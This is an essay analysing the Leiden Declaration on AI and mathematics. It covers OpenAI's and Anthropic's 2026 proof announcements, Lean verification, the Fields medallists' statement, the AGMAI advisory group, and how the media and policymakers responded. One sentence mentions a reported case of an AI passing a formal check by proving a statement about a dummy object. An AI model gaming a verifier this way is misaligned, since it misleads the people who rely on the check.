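The Leiden Declaration says that mathematical results should keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It accepts that press releases and blog posts can play "a valuable supporting role", as long as they do not replace peer review or scrutiny by other mathematicians. Most mathematicians put their papers online before a journal has reviewed them, so it was normal for OpenAI to release an unreviewed proof, but the publicity around it was unusual. Approaching stock market listings gave AI companies a motive to seek publicity, but there is no evidence that the listings determined the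 date of OpenAI's announcement.

Price posted his solution on Bloom's site, where experts examined it in public. The Decoder reported on it before the Lean check was complete, so some publicity came early, but Price had no product to sell.

### Headlines and credit

The Declaration objects to undervaluing the human contributions that "made those tools possible". Taken literally, this phrase refers to the work behind the AI itself, such as the papers and formal libraries that companies use as training data. OpenAI's post doesn't discuss this work.

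The post is better on the mathematics behind the proof. It explains Erdős's construction, credits Golod–Shafarevich theory and notes that algebraic number theorists already knew the relevant ideas well. But Alon and colleagues write in their abstract that the proof relies crucially on ideas from three sources, and the post names only one. It omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh's pigeonhole argument and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's towers of number fields.

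OpenAI mostly let mathematicians make the boldest claims for its model. The post quotes Arul Shankar's view that AI can have original ideas, but also Thomas Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught people something new. It describes the outside mathematicians' paper as giving a richer picture than the model's solution alone.

The experts' comments support Scientific American's headline the next day, "OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet". The line below it suggests that a top journal would probably have accepted the proof from a human author, which is a fair summary of Gowers's opinion. The article's opening is less accurate. It contrasts 80 years of "fruitless struggle" with "a straightforward query to a chatbot", but people had proved a much better upper limit in 1984, and the model was not a chatbot that the public could use.

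Headlines about Price differed on who had solved the problem. Scientific American credited "an amateur", whereas The Decoder credited GPT-5.4 Pro, which is closer to the truth. Neither headline mentioned the experts who made sense of the output. Scientific American's headline undervalues the tool, which is the opposite of what the Declaration warns about.

The warning against hype is one of more than twenty recommendations in the Declaration, about half of which tell individual mathematicians how to behave. Several newspapers still made the warning their headline. The Dutch newspaper NRC, which appears in Leiden University's list of coverage, instead urged readers not to let big tech decide which mathematics matters.

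Tangermann wrote that the mathematicians had warned governments about AI's ability "to solve complex mathematical problems". The recommendation is about the capabilities of AI products in general and doesn't specify which problems they can solve. Tangermann also quotes Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, on plausible arguments that turn out to be wrong. This is a real danger, but it belongs to the first threat. Since the article opens with the two Erdős results, a reader might think Goldberg doubted those proofs.

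Mind Matters' *A moment of sanity* made the confusion explicit. It interpreted the mathematicians' warning to be that people who don't understand a field will believe AI has done something it hasn't. This happened with OpenAI's retracted claim of October 2025, but not with problem 1196 or the unit distance conjecture.

Some reporting on the Declaration was also careless. The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* presents AlphaProof as the Declaration's example of results announced by press release. The Declaration does not mention AlphaProof; Portegies gave that example in Sloman's article. The Next Web also counted 17 authors instead of 16, and it reported 37 verified signatories on the first day, which is few for a headline about "the world's mathematicians", even with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement.

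### From one theorem to general reasoning

OpenAI ended its post by arguing that the result matters outside mathematics. It said that the abilities to keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant fields and produce work that survives expert scrutiny are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine, and that better mathematical reasoning can therefore make AI a better research partner.

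Much of this is reasonable, because the proof is evidence that the model had these abilities on at least one hard problem, and a biologist would find them useful. But the post gives no evidence that the model has them in biology. OpenAI called mathematics a clear testbed because its problems are precise and people can check the proofs. These same features may help AI do well in mathematics, and they are often missing elsewhere. A biologist, for example, may need months of experiments to discover that a convincing hypothesis is wrong.

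OpenAI then predicts in the post that AI will soon play "a very serious role" in the creative side of research, above all in AI research itself. One theorem cannot support so broad a forecast, though the forecast could still be right and OpenAI may have had other evidence. This prediction fits the fourth threat better than the rest of the announcement does.

The Declaration also explains why companies are interested in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a company can generate huge numbers of problems, have a model attempt them and train it on the results. This makes commercial sense if skill in proving theorems carries over to other kinds of reasoning, which the Declaration calls an assumption but doesn't argue is false. Portegies told NRC that AI's general reasoning improves as it gets better at mathematics. His view is compatible with the Declaration,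 because training on many problems could improve a model's general reasoning even if solving one of them is a poor way to measure it.

One success is a poor measure of a model's ability partly because a company can announce it without disclosing the failures. Martin told Roberts that OpenAI had devoted a great deal of resources to Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one", and that it had not revealed the model's failures. "Lucky" is probably too strong, because Anthropic's model later solved the problem too, but that is little evidence of how either model would do on others.

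Even within mathematics, Erdős problems are an unusual sample. Quanta Magazine describes mathematicians trying to work out what makes these problems special, to predict how AI might change the rest of the subject. Martin objected more generally to thinking of mathematics as a list of neatly stated problems, because it also involves developing ideas, understanding and judgment.

The second round of First Proof was a better measure. In this test, mathematicians set unpublished questions from their own research. Nature reported that the organizers gave ten problems to four AI systems and that anonymous specialists graded the answers. It called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The organizers published the results on 10 June, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Because they fixed the problems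 in advance, failures counted as well as successes. But the test measures ability in research mathematics, not in medicine or engineering.

Price drew no conclusions about general reasoning. His prompt did describe the task as a test of the model's creativity, but this was an instruction to the model and not a claim to the public.

### Is outside checking enough?

OpenAI has a good case that it met the usual standards of mathematics. It released a full proof, and on the same day nine named experts published a simpler one. Few new papers get that much scrutiny before they appear. The company also linked to the companion paper, in which Melanie Matchett Wood criticizes the AI's citations and the lack of information about failed attempts.

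A critic can reply that OpenAI chose the reviewers, the date and what to withhold. These choices do not weaken the theorem, because anyone can recheck the proof. They matter much more for the claims about the model, because outsiders cannot get the missing evidence themselves. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how often such a model succeeds, at what cost or on what kinds of problems. A government deciding how to regulate or use AI needs this information far more than it needs the theorem about unit distances.

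OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the Declaration. The closest thing to a reply came in August, when some mathematicians accused the company of misconduct over ten further results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, a spokesperson said the company met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

This defence has some merit, because mathematicians don't normally list their failed attempts or the hours they spent. But they rarely use a theorem to advertise a product, and a product's failures are relevant to judging it. The Declaration also asks human mathematicians to include in their papers a section on tools and computing resources. OpenAI's proof document describes how the company used AI but not what the computing cost, so it only partly meets that standard.

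### Criticism of the warning

*The Leiden Declaration* (2026), by the mathematician David Bachman, is one of the more detailed criticisms of the Declaration. Bachman agrees with many of the Declaration's values but thinks its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than those values. He doesn't defend corporate publicity, but several of his objections are relevant to the warning about hype.

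He objects to the suggestion that preserving these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", because it puts mathematicians' customs ahead of the growth of knowledge. Delays can hold up further research. By the end of May, mathematicians had used ideas related to the unit distance result to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, and they might have started much later if OpenAI had waited for a journal to publish its proof. But OpenAI could have released the proof just as quickly without making claims about medicine and engineering.

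Bachman also argues that human work will inevitably get less credit as AI produces more proofs. Mathematicians customarily cite the work they use directly but not everything that work depends on, so older contributions stop being cited. This is a good point about distant sources, but it doesn't excuse leaving out Ellenberg and Venkatesh, whose argument is very close to a central step of the new proof.

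His complaint that the Declaration discusses AI's dangers to society but not its wider benefits applies well to the advice for policymakers, which warns against overestimating AI but not against underestimating it. The Declaration acknowledges enthusiasm about new discoveries only in the preamble. A politician who remembered just the four-word heading could easily dismiss a result that most of the experts OpenAI consulted thought important.

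Mathematicians also have their own interests. Roberts asked the authors whether people might see them as "circling the wagons" around an outdated profession. In a passage reproduced in Silicon Reckoner, Ochigame replied that he did not expect technology to make mathematics obsolete. He feared that a few corporations would impose "an impoverished view of mathematics" and destroy the institutions that support it. He added that the most precious parts of mathematics "cannot ever be automated". This is also a sweeping claim about what AI can do, and he gave no evidence for it.

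Experts can also have conflicts of interest, because some work for AI companies or may soon do so. The Declaration acknowledges that industry has offered mathematicians lucrative jobs, and Jacob Tsimerman, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI. The advice that policymakers consult experts doesn't explain how to weigh the opinions of those with such ties.

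## Has the warning held up since June 2026?

"Don't believe the hype" can plausibly be read as a warning that company announcements are a poor basis for judgment and policy, or as a claim that companies were exaggerating what AI could do in mathematics. The first reading has held up much better, since outsiders still had trouble learning how companies got their results, even when the theorems were right. The second was weakened in November, when a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

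Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, was closer to the second reading. In his June column for Columbia University, he wrote that both optimists and pessimists worried about industry publicity distorting the purposes of mathematics. Companies can use a correct theorem for such publicity as easily as a false one.

### What AI proved after June

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes AI as of May 2026, and the models soon changed. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven days later, the company announced that the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute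 offers $1 million each.

Outside confirmation took longer. On 14 September, *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, still described OpenAI's proof as unverified. By 27 November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, by two Dutch mathematicians (Brune and van Erven, 2026), listed Navier–Stokes among the long-standing problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

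The next landmark, on 6 October, was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function that determine how regularly the primes are spaced. These zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes them from a quarter of the strip.

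This limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate. The new limit is roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis gives roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, these limits are about 10^21 and 10^12.

The check on this result was strong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean version, which someone else replicated. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little chance that it differs from the intended claim. The paper also quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that for a human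 it would be "an instant Fields Medal".

The full hypothesis followed six weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed it the next day. The Chinese science news site 科学网 (2026), in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, describes their four checks:

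- The statement came directly from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed it repeatedly.
- Dozens of researchers compiled the code independently, without errors, and got identical proof files.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the standard statement, which the developers had put in an isolated file that depended only on Mathlib.
- Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

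The third check rules out the kind of failure *LeanMarathon* reported in June, in which an AI proved something about a dummy object. The confirmation does not cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions. Alpöge's proof therefore does not make OpenAI's October theorem redundant, because that theorem covers one such family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

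The Declaration does not claim that AI could not do such work. Anyone who read it that way was wrong within months, and an official who remembered only the heading and discounted AI mathematics from then on would have been badly misinformed. The Declaration's advice to consult experts would have served a policymaker well in November. Lean's developers had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

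### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a statement. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to what companies do with this ability.

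The medallists mainly argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. A company that treats the problem as a benchmark can stop at the solution. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or citations, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism.

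The statement calls on mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently but doesn't propose how. The Leiden Declaration, by contrast, makes specific recommendations, including stronger legal protection for authors and regulation of the AI industry. It also involved wide consultation with other mathematicians, which Tao regretted the medallists had no time for.

The Leiden Declaration warned policymakers about exaggeration, but by September the medallists were worried about how much AI could do.

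Сизов calls the medallists' statement a result of the Leiden Declaration. The two overlap, especially on credit, and Tao, Peter Scholze and Elon Lindenstrauss supported both. But Tao traces the statement to discussions among the medallists over the previous week, which included the Navier–Stokes announcement. So this statement, unlike the Leiden Declaration, was probably prompted in part by a company announcement.

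That week, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also accused OpenAI of misconduct. He said the company had pressured him not to name a co-author from Anthropic on a solution to a major problem, and he asked whether it had used his work in Codex to produce its own proof. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him as writing "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, so he was not belittling AI's ability. His accusations concern credit and conduct. An announcement by one of the parties is a poor source on those questions, and a Lean check can't settle them.

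The episode also changed some opinions of the companies. Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video in May, but in September he called it "that infamous advertisement" and said companies were racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society", as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the medallists' statement by 22 September, far more than have signed the Leiden Declaration. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he didn't want to tell them, or himself, that this was wrong. He had little reason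 to celebrate AI's success, because language models had removed one of the main motivations for his Cambridge group's research into how people find proofs, which aimed to enable computers to do the same.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. Its nine members include Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who both contributed to the companion paper on unit distances, and Ulrike Tillmann, vice-president of the International Mathematical Union. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that members accept no payment for this work and have no power over any company's decisions.

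OpenAI publicized the arrangement on 21 September and said its new model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It gave no details, so AGMAI's first task was to advise the company on how to release them.

Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, joined the group despite some doubts. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) accepts that companies can ignore the group's advice and will try to use whatever it says for publicity, but he thinks mathematicians can hardly complain about "abject levels of scholarship" in recent releases if they refuse to explain how to do better. Jerome Buzzi replied in a comment that companies interested in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to help them.

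AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that do so anyway, it advises against treating mathematical results as marketing and sets out what they should publish.

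### Hundreds of results in one day

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's recommendations. The company followed some of them.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and called such testing important |
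| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Publish the time and computing cost of each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
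| Pay for work to help people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

On 16 October OpenAI also pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

Disclosing the number of attempts, about 4,000, was an improvement on May, when OpenAI gave no such figure. The 372 problems are roughly 9% of those attempts. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all attempts, and another 27% as solved in special cases.

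Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two figures may not be comparable, because the October results used too little computing to have involved the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A policymaker who saw only the 9% would have formed a very different impression from one who saw only the 45%.

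Only 78 of the 372 results in the release, or 21%, are counterexamples. This also weakens the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, as it did for unit distances.

Nobody could quickly check so much mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, as Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. They add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the collection matched the original problems.

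Some of the manuscripts depend on each other, which makes them harder to check. For example, one concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can do this relies on two other new results from the same release, both still unconfirmed on 10 October. An expert would have had to check all three before telling a government that the problem was solved.

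The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians had launched in September, rejected the release the next day. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," AHM (2026) wrote, calling it "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association was right that the company had ignored AGMAI's first request, but its claim that the release did not advance mathematics is hard to defend given the theorem on the zeta function.

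### Proofs that nobody has read

Lean can confirm a proof that no person understands, so checking a proof is now a separate task from understanding it. The extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge and Claude's written version runs to more than 250,000 pages and would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Because of its length, they did not publish it, so the public has only the code and a four-page explanation.

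Tao warned on the day of the release that mathematicians would need a long time to digest the proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was inclined to believe it but thought its ideas would take time to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. The institute requires formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it considers awarding a prize.

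Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks mathematicians will adapt. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. It is a fair precedent, but people wrote that proof, and each part had an author who could explain it.

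In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) calls the missing understanding a "technical debt", a programmers' term for work that a shortcut leaves for later. Cohn argues that people can't simply request the answers they need, because without understanding they don't know what to ask. This matters for policy too, since a government may be able to rely on Lean to check whether a theorem is true, but it still needs mathematicians to explain what the theorem is good for.

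### Early-career mathematicians

The Leiden Declaration said that AI's threats to mathematics would often fall hardest on students and early-career researchers. After OpenAI's October release, The Straits Times reported that experts also expected the upheaval to affect students most, especially graduate students about to join the profession. This is a forecast, so it doesn't show how many young mathematicians have left the field or will leave.

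The Fields medallists are concerned about training because they often suggest problems to students mainly to develop the students' skills, and AI can increasingly produce the results without anyone learning from the work. Gowers did not sign the statement, but he agrees that people learn a lot from thinking about a problem even if they never solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unsolved. He failed but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials.

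Brune and van Erven think young mathematicians can still have a rich role, provided the people who control hiring, teaching and funding make room for it. They recommend giving higher status to digesting and explaining results.

### Did policymakers take the advice?

No government, funder or journal seems to have announced that it consulted mathematicians because of the Leiden Declaration. The Declaration's website lists four institutional endorsements, from the International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and a Carnegie Mellon institute for computer-aided reasoning. All four represent mathematicians or people who build tools for them. Officials may have sought advice privately, and six months is a short time for policy to change.

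In August, The Inquirer (2026) described growing concern among lawmakers that AI would replace white-collar workers, and reported that some mathematicians saw their own situation as a preview of what other professions might face. This shows that politicians were paying attention to AI, but not that they asked mathematicians how to interpret the results.

The Declaration has had a clearer influence among mathematicians. Brune and van Erven explicitly build on it in their draft vision for the Netherlands, prepared for discussion at a workshop on 4 December. They write that when mathematics informs an important decision in industry or policy, someone must understand the result well enough to explain and stand behind it.

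In the best-documented case of anyone asking mathematicians for advice, OpenAI approached the future members of AGMAI and then disregarded their first request. AGMAI offers recommendations to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Its stated purpose does not include advising governments.
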